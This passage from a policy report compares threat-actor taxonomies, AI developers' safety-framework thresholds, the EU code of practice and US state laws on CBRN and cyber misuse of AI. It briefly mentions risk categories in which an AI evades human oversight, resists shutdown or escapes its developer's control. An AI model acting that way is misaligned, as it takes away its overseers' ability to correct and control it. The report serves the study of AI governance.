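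A biologist might have the money and free time for an OC2 operation but computer skills that fall short even of OC1. A hobbyist hacker with no laboratory experience would rank above him. This ranking correctly reflects which of them is more likely to steal a model, but it is a poor guide to which of them is the greater concern for biological misuse.

### Sorting by behaviour

Defenders can also describe attackers by what they do. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, set out the Cyber Kill Chain while working at the defence company Lockheed Martin. They were writing about "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced and trained adversaries whose campaigns last for years. The chain has seven stages:

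1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker prepares something harmful to send, such as an infected document.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target.
4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a flaw to run harmful code.
5. Installation: the attacker sets up a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the attacker operates the foothold from a distance.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, such as copying files.

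Defenders use the chain to look for places where they could interrupt an attack. (Weaponisation here has nothing to do with the biological kind in NIST's table of tasks.)

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a model that helps investigators link separate events by describing each one's adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. If two break-ins relied on the same server, for instance, an investigator might suspect that the same group was behind both. The adversary is often what the investigator is trying to identify. As Zhang notes, the model is a way of organising an investigation and does not list classes of actor.

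MITRE ATT&CK, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques based on real incidents. Security teams use it to imitate known attackers in exercises and to look for gaps in their defences. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, so it is more relevant to protecting a model than to understanding how people might misuse one.

These records are very useful when the attackers of concern are already active. If a criminal group has broken into hospitals in the same way for three years, it will probably do something similar with an AI model's help, and its record may show which steps currently slow it down. But Zhang argues that a developer about to release a model also has to think about people who have not yet acted.

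These newcomers matter because some of them might not act without the model. In the earlier invented example of accessibility, a model added 50 new attackers to an existing 100. A catalogue of past attacks would describe only the original 100 and miss the 50 who became attackers because of the model. In biology, records are limited even for existing actors, and NIST listed the limited historical data on chemical and biological attacks as an obstacle to estimating the baseline risk.

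Records are also incomplete for the strongest attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Anyone who counts only detected operations will therefore underestimate what advanced attackers can do and how often they attack.

This problem affects the Kill Chain less than ATT&CK. Even a first-time intruder has to find a target and get something harmful into it, so the stages can help forecast attacks as well as investigate them. NIST's advice to set out the chain of tasks in each threat profile applies the same idea to other domains. However, a list of stages only describes the tasks and doesn't indicate who could carry them out.

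None of these schemes covers the biologist. They catalogue past behaviour, and he is not linked to any incidents, servers or victims, so they could include him only after he had attempted misuse.

### Categories written for AI misuse

Two schemes deal directly with AI misuse. The older, as Zhang describes it, comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2024 work on the near-term effects of AI on biological misuse. It separates individuals from groups and rates both on their capabilities in AI research, training foundation models, customising models and biological research.

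Here the biologist's degree does affect his classification. He would be an individual with some ability in biological research and almost none in the other three areas. But those three areas may not matter much in his case, since he doesn't have to train or customise a model if an ordinary one answers his questions. They are probably also a weaker guide to what anyone can do than they were in 2024, because AI agents can now do a lot of the programming that customising a model involves. Zhang does not list money, time or access to materials as dimensions.

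NIST covered more of these in the chemical and biological appendix to its second draft. It first distinguished between state actors, who often have several expert scientists, extensive resources and specialised facilities, and non-state actors, who usually have less of everything and may have different motives. It then gave three illustrative profiles of non-state actors:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and potential access to relevant facilities;
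- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD or equivalent experience in a relevant field of biology;
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

The biologist falls between the last two. He knows much less than someone with a PhD, but calling his expertise "limited" would group him with people who have never worked in a laboratory. A developer who had to choose might recruit testers with doctorates or testers with no background in biology, and neither group would resemble him. NIST offered the profiles only as examples, so this isn't really an error, but a reader could easily treat them as a complete list.

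NIST also suggested assessing each category of actor on four dimensions:

- scientific expertise and laboratory experience, including tacit knowledge and people to ask for technical help;
- available time and operational constraints;
- ability to acquire materials, including access to facilities, suppliers and money;
- ability to access and use foundation models.

NIST's four dimensions describe the biologist much better. He has some laboratory experience but nobody to ask for help, plenty of time, little ability to acquire materials, and an unknown ability to use models. But the dimensions have no tiers. NIST did not say how much laboratory experience counts as a lot, or how much money counts as a little, so two developers could describe an actor in the same words on all four dimensions and still have different people in mind. Zhang's own taxonomy is an attempt to supply such tiers.

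NIST's dimension for foundation models is its most valuable addition, because nothing in the STIX vocabularies or RAND's levels corresponds to it. Two people with the same training and budget may get very different results from the same model if one is better at elicitation. However, the dimension also includes the potential to steal a model's weights. Someone may be excellent at elicitation and have no chance of stealing weights, so it would be clearer to rate the two abilities separately.

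Motive is not one of the four dimensions, although NIST mentioned it when separating state from non-state actors and when discussing barriers. NIST also invited organisations to consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. These researchers resemble the "accidental insider" in STIX. Planning for them may well be wise, but they are not threat actors in a document about deliberate misuse.

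How a developer classifies likely misusers affects which safeguards it chooses. NIST suggested that many chemical and biological risks are manageable with basic access restrictions and user verification, which keep out unsophisticated actors. A developer might need the strongest protection for its weights only if it expects sophisticated, well-resourced actors. A developer that misclassifies likely misusers could spend heavily on preventing theft and neglect the people who sign up for access. Partly for this reason, NIST wanted government agencies, which have access to sensitive information about real actors, to supply developers with threat profiles.

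#### Motivation and sophistication in cyber misuse

In the cyber appendix, NIST reasoned that there are too many attackers for a developer to predict what each one will do, but that they differ too much to treat as one group. It therefore recommended grouping together actors who carry out similar activities, mainly by their motivation and sophistication.

The main division is between hackers associated with states and criminals who want money. A developer can divide each group further by motivation, separating espionage from sabotage, or ransomware from intellectual property theft. It can also separate actors who use zero-day vulnerabilities or custom-made tools from less sophisticated ones who rely on simpler methods and off-the-shelf tools. NIST added actors who fit neither main group: sellers of attack tools or access, "hacktivists" with an ideological cause, and individuals who want to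 do harm.

NIST used "sophistication" to mean access to both expertise and resources, whereas OASIS uses it to mean skill alone. A talented student with no money might be an "expert" in a STIX record, but it is unclear how sophisticated NIST would consider that student. Anyone combining data from both would have to check which meaning applies.

The cyber appendix also has no equivalent of the four chemical and biological dimensions. The biologist would count there as an unsophisticated individual who wants to do harm. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, but a developer who wants one list of actors for both domains can't simply merge the two appendices.

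### What would change an actor's category?

The table changes one fact about the biologist at a time and shows whether his category changes in each scheme. It assumes that he starts as "unknown, independent, none" in STIX and below OC1 on RAND's scale.

| Change | STIX vocabularies | Operational capacity | NIST's chemical and biological categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| He earns a PhD in a relevant field | No change | No change | Fits the profile of an individual with advanced expertise |
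| He inherits $1 million | No change | Unclear: an OC3 budget with less than OC1 skill | Better able to acquire materials, but no profile fits |
| An AI company hires him and gives him access to its weights | May become a "spy" or "disgruntled insider" | Rises to OC3 | Better able to access a model |
| He adopts a political cause | Becomes a "terrorist" | No change | No change |
| He learns to get much better work out of AI models | No change | No change | Better able to use a model |

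A developer testing for biological misuse should consider the man's PhD, inheritance and skill with models, since each could bring him closer to succeeding. Only NIST's dimensions reflect all three. His political cause probably has less effect on what he could achieve, although it might affect whether he tries and whom he attacks. For a company protecting its weights, his job matters most, and RAND's scale rightly moves him up several levels for it, even though he has learned nothing new.

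## What do AI developers' own safety frameworks say?

Developers set their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more have joined them since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

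All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, and nine set capability thresholds. The threats they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Their scope varies a good deal. G42, an Emirati company, lists only biological threats and cyberattacks. OpenAI also covers chemical weapons, and Microsoft covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Cohere, a Canadian company, concentrates on harms such as malware and child sexual exploitation.

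### Which frameworks name an actor?

Zhang's taxonomy starts from a survey of the same twelve developers, using the policies available on 21 April 2026. Zhang copied every phrase that described a threat actor in connection with CBRN or cyber misuse, and sorted them by developer and domain. This method captures only what companies publish, so a company with an empty entry may still have a detailed, unpublished profile that its staff use when they design tests.

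Four of the twelve developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) name no threat actors for chemical and biological weapons or for cyberattacks. Anthropic names several for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, so five developers in total name no cyber attacker.

A stricter count would be six, because the teams of human experts in Meta's only cyber entry are not attackers. The entry uses the time they would take to find something as a benchmark for the model's performance. G42's entry is also thin, with only a "determined actor" and a list of techniques for getting more out of a model.

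Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia are also the three companies whose frameworks METR found to have no capability thresholds. A company that hasn't promised to act at a particular level of ability has less reason to specify whose ability it means. xAI does have thresholds, but METR notes that it relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A company can use a benchmark score as a threshold without saying who might misuse the model. Outsiders can easily check the score, but they can't tell from it who the company thinks would benefit from such a model.

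### Magic's undergraduate and the "low-skilled actor"

Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, gave the most specific description of an attacker in Zhang's survey. Its 2024 policy described a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million in compute and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" in its cyber thresholds, and Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" in its CBRN threshold. Zhang's table gives no figures for either phrase.

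An evaluator could use Magic's description to design a test in which recruited computer science students have three months and at most $1 million to spend on computing. Given only the phrase "low-skilled actor", the evaluator would have to decide the participants' background, time limit and budget.

The choice of limits can greatly change the result. Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Zhang asks whether five attempts or 100 would better reflect the time and money an actor has. If a model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 10% with five attempts and 87% with 100. Magic's attacker clearly has the resources for 100 attempts, but it is unclear whether Microsoft's does.

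Magic's profile has weaknesses too. "Substantial chance" could mean 10% or 60%, and "critical infrastructure" includes both a small water company and a national power grid. The attacker is also unusual, because one student has the several months and $1 million that RAND's scale assigns to ten experienced professionals. But Magic gave these details, so critics can at least object to them.

Several companies promise that their tests will be realistic. Microsoft wants the resources that testers use for elicitation to reflect those available to actors, and OpenAI wants to approximate the high end of what threat actors could elicit. Meta intends to model competent, motivated adversaries, taking account of money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Zhang argues that realism depends on the actor, so nobody can check such a promise unless the company describes the actor in enough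 detail. This seems right, since five attempts by an amateur and 10,000 by an intelligence service could both be realistic.

### Chemical and biological thresholds

Any comparison of thresholds has to allow for revisions to the frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the second version. OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but appears not to have published one by December. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (September 2025) and Microsoft's framework (February 2025) were current when Zhang did the survey, and either company may have revised its policy since.

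The table condenses the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | First major threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Lets a well-resourced team develop and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist |
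| OpenAI | Helps "novices" create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Gives low to medium resourced actors enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta | Spreads known medium-impact weapons to small cells of low or moderate skill | Helps well-resourced, highly skilled groups to produce high-impact weapons, or novel ones |
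| Microsoft | Helps a medium-skilled actor with a known threat, or an expert with a novel one | Makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled actor, or helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel one |

Meta's tasks in the table come from the previous version of its framework, as METR quoted it. The actors in the 2026 version are nearly the same.

#### Who is a novice?

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's equivalent is a person or group with a "basic technical background", such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Microsoft gives a STEM education as its example of a *medium*-skilled actor. A biology graduate is therefore a novice to OpenAI but medium-skilled to Microsoft. G42 describes someone less qualified, with "only introductory biology experience". Amazon refers to a "non-subject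 matter expert", which could mean anyone from a school-leaver to a professor in an unrelated field.

This affects a company's decisions. Suppose a model could guide the hypothetical biologist, who has a degree and two years of laboratory work, to a known biological weapon, but could not do the same for anyone with less training. The model would cross the first threshold in the table for OpenAI and Microsoft, and for Anthropic too if the weapon could cause a catastrophe. Now suppose a better model could also guide people with no scientific education. Microsoft would rate that model "critical" instead of "high". OpenAI and Anthropic would keep it at the same level as the first model, because their higher thresholds concern experts and novel weapons.

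Two companies could thus test the same model, get the same results and announce different risk levels. A "critical" rating at one company and a "high" rating at another would reflect differences in the companies' definitions more than differences between models.

The companies' thresholds also differ in how much of an attack the person must be able to carry out. OpenAI's requires a novice only to create the threat, Anthropic's requires a novice to deploy it as well, and Microsoft's requires a medium-skilled actor to deliver it. Making an agent and spreading it are separate stages with separate obstacles, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold well before Anthropic's.

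#### Who is an expert, and what is "well-resourced"?

Microsoft defines an expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field. Anthropic's higher threshold involves much rarer expertise, since the model has to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("hundreds" is the example given). In this threshold, the team that lacks the necessary expertise includes people with recent PhDs. OpenAI's higher threshold refers to "an expert" without defining the term further.

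Anthropic is also the only one of these five to attach a rough sum to "well-resourced". Its example is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The company says it wants to focus on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. It also specifies the harm (consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19) and the baseline for comparison (a world with only the best AI models of 2023).

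This actor has changed twice in about a year. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for uplift to "moderately resourced state programs". Zhang's survey records that by April 2026 the example had become "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and the "well-resourced team" most likely dates from then. The definition no longer mentions states, and a few million dollars is little compared with what a state could spend, so the change from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced" does not mean that the company now has richer attackers in mind.

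#### What is the help compared with?

Uplift also depends on what the person would use instead. OpenAI measures uplift against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

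In an earlier example, 10 out of 100 novices completed a laboratory exercise without AI, 38 did so with a free model and 40 with a new one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would compare the new model with no AI and count 30 extra successes, while Microsoft would compare it with the free model and count two. This choice of baseline could easily matter more than the definition of a novice.

Each approach has a drawback. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful company if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline could allow what it calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each added two successes per hundred, each increase might be too small to count as significant, but together they would raise the number from 10 to 30.

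### Cyber thresholds

The thresholds for cyberattacks are much less attached to particular people.

| Developer | Threshold | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* | None |
| OpenAI | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | None in the thresholds; "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" elsewhere |
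| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale | None in the threshold; "well-resourced state actors" elsewhere |
| Meta | Finds what human expert teams would need at least a month to find, far more cheaply or quickly | None |
| Microsoft | High: helps with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: helps find and exploit major flaws, or develop novel strategies against hardened targets | High: low-to-medium skilled. Critical: low-skilled for major flaws; well-resourced expert for novel strategies |

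Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet California's transparency law. The framework has tiers for evaluating models, but Zhang, whose survey included it, found no description of a cyber attacker in it. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyber offence and CBRN. OpenAI (2026) said when publishing it in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

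Leaving out the attacker is more defensible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A person has to handle a biological weapon at some stage, so it matters who that person is. If a model can carry out an entire cyberattack, its user's skill hardly matters. OpenAI's "critical" level describes that situation. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. It said that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

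The words about tools and access show that an attack still depends on an actor. Someone has to want the attack, pay for the computing power and get hold of the model. For an autonomous model, a useful profile of that actor would probably include less about computer skills and more about money, access and motive, which OpenAI's threshold leaves out.

### What the companies agree on

The Forum's 2025 report on risk taxonomy is most useful for its account of why some dangers belong in a safety framework and others do not. A risk should have four features:

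- The model adds to the danger, and is not merely a substitute for a search engine or another existing tool.
- The harm could be severe and large, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could come too quickly to stop, or could be irreversible.

The Forum believes three domains meet these conditions: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems acting against human intentions. Every member's framework covered at least two of these domains, but the Forum acknowledges that members differ in how they assess likelihood, how they think the harm would come about and what they do to prevent it.

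The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) describes an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The paper also says that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities as a major marker, and that several specify well-defended targets.

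The report also includes the members' own wording as of January 2026. Five of the six companies mention unknown or new flaws, so the agreement on zero-day vulnerabilities is real. But only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's level of skill, and Amazon's attacker is "moderately skilled", with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, which is more than most people would call limited expertise. The other four describe what the model can do or how much harm could follow. The consensus about models that help non-experts may well exist in the discussions on which the Forum based its report, but most of the companies had not written it into their thresholds.

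Companies agree even less on how much help is too much. They write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum acknowledges that they must use their own judgement about what these words mean. The Forum also found limited agreement on what counts as security "best practice", although some thresholds depend on whether a target follows it.

Even so, most frameworks use capability thresholds rather than thresholds based on training compute or risk. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. The Forum explains that the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while risk is the real concern but very hard to estimate.

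### Do the frameworks neglect states and organised groups?

One could object that companies focus on a lone novice with a virus and neglect the states and organised groups that could do the most damage. The Forum largely concedes this for cyberattacks, acknowledging in its February report that frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, "though these actors may be most capable of enabling the greatest harm".

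For biology, the objection is only partly right. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first thresholds concern people with modest training, and Google DeepMind's only threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources. But Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have thresholds that involve experts. Anthropic and Meta also explicitly describe organised teams, and even the least skilled attackers in Meta's framework work in small cells rather than alone.

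The frameworks barely mention states, however. Google DeepMind is the only company in Zhang's survey to name state actors as a threat, which it does in the cyber domain. OpenAI refers to "non-state actors". Anthropic still mentions people backed by "top-tier states", but in connection with models that could automate research, not with biological weapons. No company in the survey names organised crime in either domain, which is odd given how prominent criminal groups are as cybersecurity threats.

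The companies give several reasons for their focus:

- **Less capable people gain more.** Developers are particularly concerned about AI giving less-resourced actors abilities that only a few well-resourced ones had before, according to the Forum. Skilled attackers may get less immediate value from the same tools.
- **There are many of them.** In its changelog for May 2025, Anthropic explained that its first CBRN threat model involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a widely usable way around the safeguards than through theft. It therefore excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard for that threshold.
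- **They are unlikely to steal the model.** Google DeepMind expects those who would gain the most CBRN uplift to pose no substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3 groups.
- **States may show more restraint.** The Forum suggests that highly skilled, well-resourced actors may pay more attention to international norms and values.

The point about restraint is the weakest. It might hold for using biological weapons, but states have a long record of cyberattacks. The Forum adds that such actors could also be capable of great harm.

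The argument that less capable people gain more is stronger, but it depends on how one measures the gain. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a severe attack from 0.1% to 1.1%, and a skilled team's from 40% to 50%. The novice becomes eleven times as likely to succeed and the team only 1.25 times as likely. But the model adds 0.1 expected attacks for each team that tries, and only 0.01 for each novice. Helping 200 novices would therefore add as much expected harm as helping 20 such teams, and less if the teams' attacks are worse.

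The focus on novices is reasonable if a great many of them would attempt attacks, or if skilled teams gain almost nothing. For biology in the early 2020s, both conditions seemed plausible to many people, since models mostly repeated textbook knowledge that a state's scientists already had. This is harder to believe for cyber in late 2026, when a model can search for unknown flaws unaided. A skilled team can use that ability as easily as a novice and is better able to exploit the results. The Forum lists as an open question how to weigh uplift across a large population of novices against uplift to a single actor planning one large attack.

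The marginal-risk condition has a similar effect. A framework designed for harms that existing tools do not already allow will tend to leave out anyone who could already do great harm without the model. That is fair for judging whether a particular model changes anything, but readers may mistake the list of thresholds for a list of the most dangerous people.

### Developers that publish nothing

Zhang points out that the most detailed descriptions come mainly from companies that don't release their models' weights. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed which threat actors they consider. The twelve companies in the survey don't include DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. These developers may well assess misuse privately, but outsiders can't examine the assumptions behind their releases.

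A company that releases open-weight models can also publish a safety framework. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, after assessing how well it would resist tampering.

A mistaken profile also does more harm when the developer releases the model's weights. A company that hosts its own model and discovers that it underestimated criminal groups can restrict access, monitor accounts or withdraw the model. None of these remedies works once people have downloaded the weights. An open-weight developer's original profile therefore has to cover people who will remove the safeguards by further training and people who will combine the model years later with tools that do not yet exist.

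## What do laws and official codes say?

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some governments now require them. California already requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and New York will do so from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. Most of the leading American AI companies have also signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to writing one.

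| Text | Does it name capabilities or only harms? | Does it specify who might misuse the model? | Who fills the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Both: four risks and 14 broad capabilities | Only for model theft | The developer, subject to review by the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly harms, with a phrase on the level of help | No | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | No | The developer, though a state office can make rules |
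| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | No | The developer, with a yearly audit against its own framework |

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what this means in practice. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

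The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

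Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- **CBRN:** the model enables attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

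The CBRN and cyber entries cover both "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. A developer that considers only novices would therefore miss the second part of each entry. The code does not define "significantly".

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. To help them, the code lists 14 model capabilities that could be sources of risk, which fall roughly into three groups:

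- Four are abilities to do particular kinds of harm: offensive cyber operations, CBRN and other weapons, serious infringement of fundamental rights, and manipulation or deception.
- Seven concern independence: operating autonomously, learning new tasks, long-term planning, reasoning about itself, evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself, and automating AI research.
- Three concern contact with the world: handling several media such as images and audio, using tools, and controlling physical systems.

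Most frontier models can already use tools and interpret images, so having a listed capability is not alarming by itself. The list is more useful as a reminder that ordinary abilities can become dangerous in combination. It has no performance levels that would help a developer decide when a model has become too capable, so signatories must define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

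#### What the code requires about actors

The code's list of other risk sources includes the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". Signatories must also write scenarios for each risk, but they decide how many are appropriate and how detailed to make them. The glossary's only requirement for a scenario is that the risk might materialise in it. Scenarios can therefore leave out the actor, which NIST's drafts require in a threat profile.

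The rules on testing are stricter. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to each scenario, so they need some actor in mind. Whichever actor they choose, they must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, so they cannot justify a weak test by assuming a less capable attacker. But the choice of actor still affects whom a signatory recruits for an uplift study and which results it finds worrying.

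The code is much more specific about model theft. Every signatory must plan to protect its models against insiders and certain outside groups. The code's description of those groups matches RAND's OC3 almost exactly, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars. The code has no comparable description of someone who opens an account and asks for help with a weapon.

### The three state laws

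California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", whose definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

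- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The original bill used the term "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and its amendment in March 2026, and that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

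The bill text of Illinois's SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly as *SB0315*, uses the same numerical limits and the same phrase about expert-level assistance. That text predates the final version, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows California's and New York's definitions. Governor Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later.

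#### What the definition leaves out

Because the harm must come from a single incident, a series of smaller harms may never legally count as a catastrophe. If criminals used a model in 300 separate ransomware attacks that each cost $5 million, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. NIST's concept of misuse risk would include all the attacks.

The condition about human oversight is more surprising. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find flaws and write attack tools, but its members choose the targets and direct each step. On a plain reading, the resulting cyberattack would not count as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it did, because people were supervising the model. (A court might decide otherwise if a person only named the target and left the model to do the rest.) The EU code would treat the same attack as cyber offence if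 it were sophisticated and large enough. A developer could therefore leave human-directed cyberattacks out of its framework and still comply with SB 53, although Microsoft's published thresholds, for example, cover this kind of help from a model.

"Expert-level assistance" is the only phrase in the definition about how much help a model gives, and neither California nor New York defines it. It could mean advice as good as an expert's, or enough help for the user to do what an expert could. A model that troubleshoots worse than an expert wouldn't meet the first reading, but it might meet the second by giving a novice a great deal of help. The second reading also depends on who the user is, which the definition doesn't specify.

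The definition gives some guidance on marginal risk by excluding the risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website as the other source, but not another company's open-weight model. This baseline is closer to Google DeepMind's, which excludes generative AI, than to Microsoft's, which includes existing models.

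### Who fills the gap?

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds and which threat actors to consider. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to only three of the law's definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its review could therefore change which companies the law regulates, but not which harms or actors those companies plan for.

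The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the state's regulator more discretion by letting a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the Act and consider further publication requirements. From 2028, the office must also include any recommended changes to the law in its yearly report.

Illinois added an independent auditor in SB 315. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own stated protocols, but doesn't test whether the developer chose sensible categories. According to the law firm Akerman, SB 315 does not on its face let the state decide which models are good or bad.

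The EU's AI Office has the best chance of noticing a poor choice of threat actor. Signatories must give it their full frameworks and a report on each model, including their risk modelling results and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must also justify their tiers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

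Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to read the reports carefully, since the safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but repeating the companies' tests would take many more people.

### Two companies that both comply

Suppose two companies develop equally capable models. The first plans for misuse by biology graduates working alone, and the second for misuse by teams of people with PhDs. In uplift studies, either model raises the graduates' success rate at a laboratory exercise from 10% to 40%, but the teams' rate only from 80% to 82%. The first company finds that its model has crossed the company's threshold, so it restricts access. The second finds almost no uplift among the teams it chose to study, so it releases its model with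 ordinary safeguards.

Both companies can comply with all three state laws if they publish their frameworks, follow them and report the results honestly. An Illinois auditor would have no reason to fail either one. In the EU, the AI Office could at least ask the second company why it ignored the lower barrier for graduates, since the code explicitly mentions barriers to entry.

Companies already differ in this way. OpenAI and Microsoft have both signed the code, but a biology graduate counts as a novice in one framework and medium-skilled in the other. xAI signed the safety chapter, but Zhang found no threat actor in its public framework for CBRN or cyber misuse. xAI may have described one to the AI Office in private.

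### Should the law leave the categories to developers?

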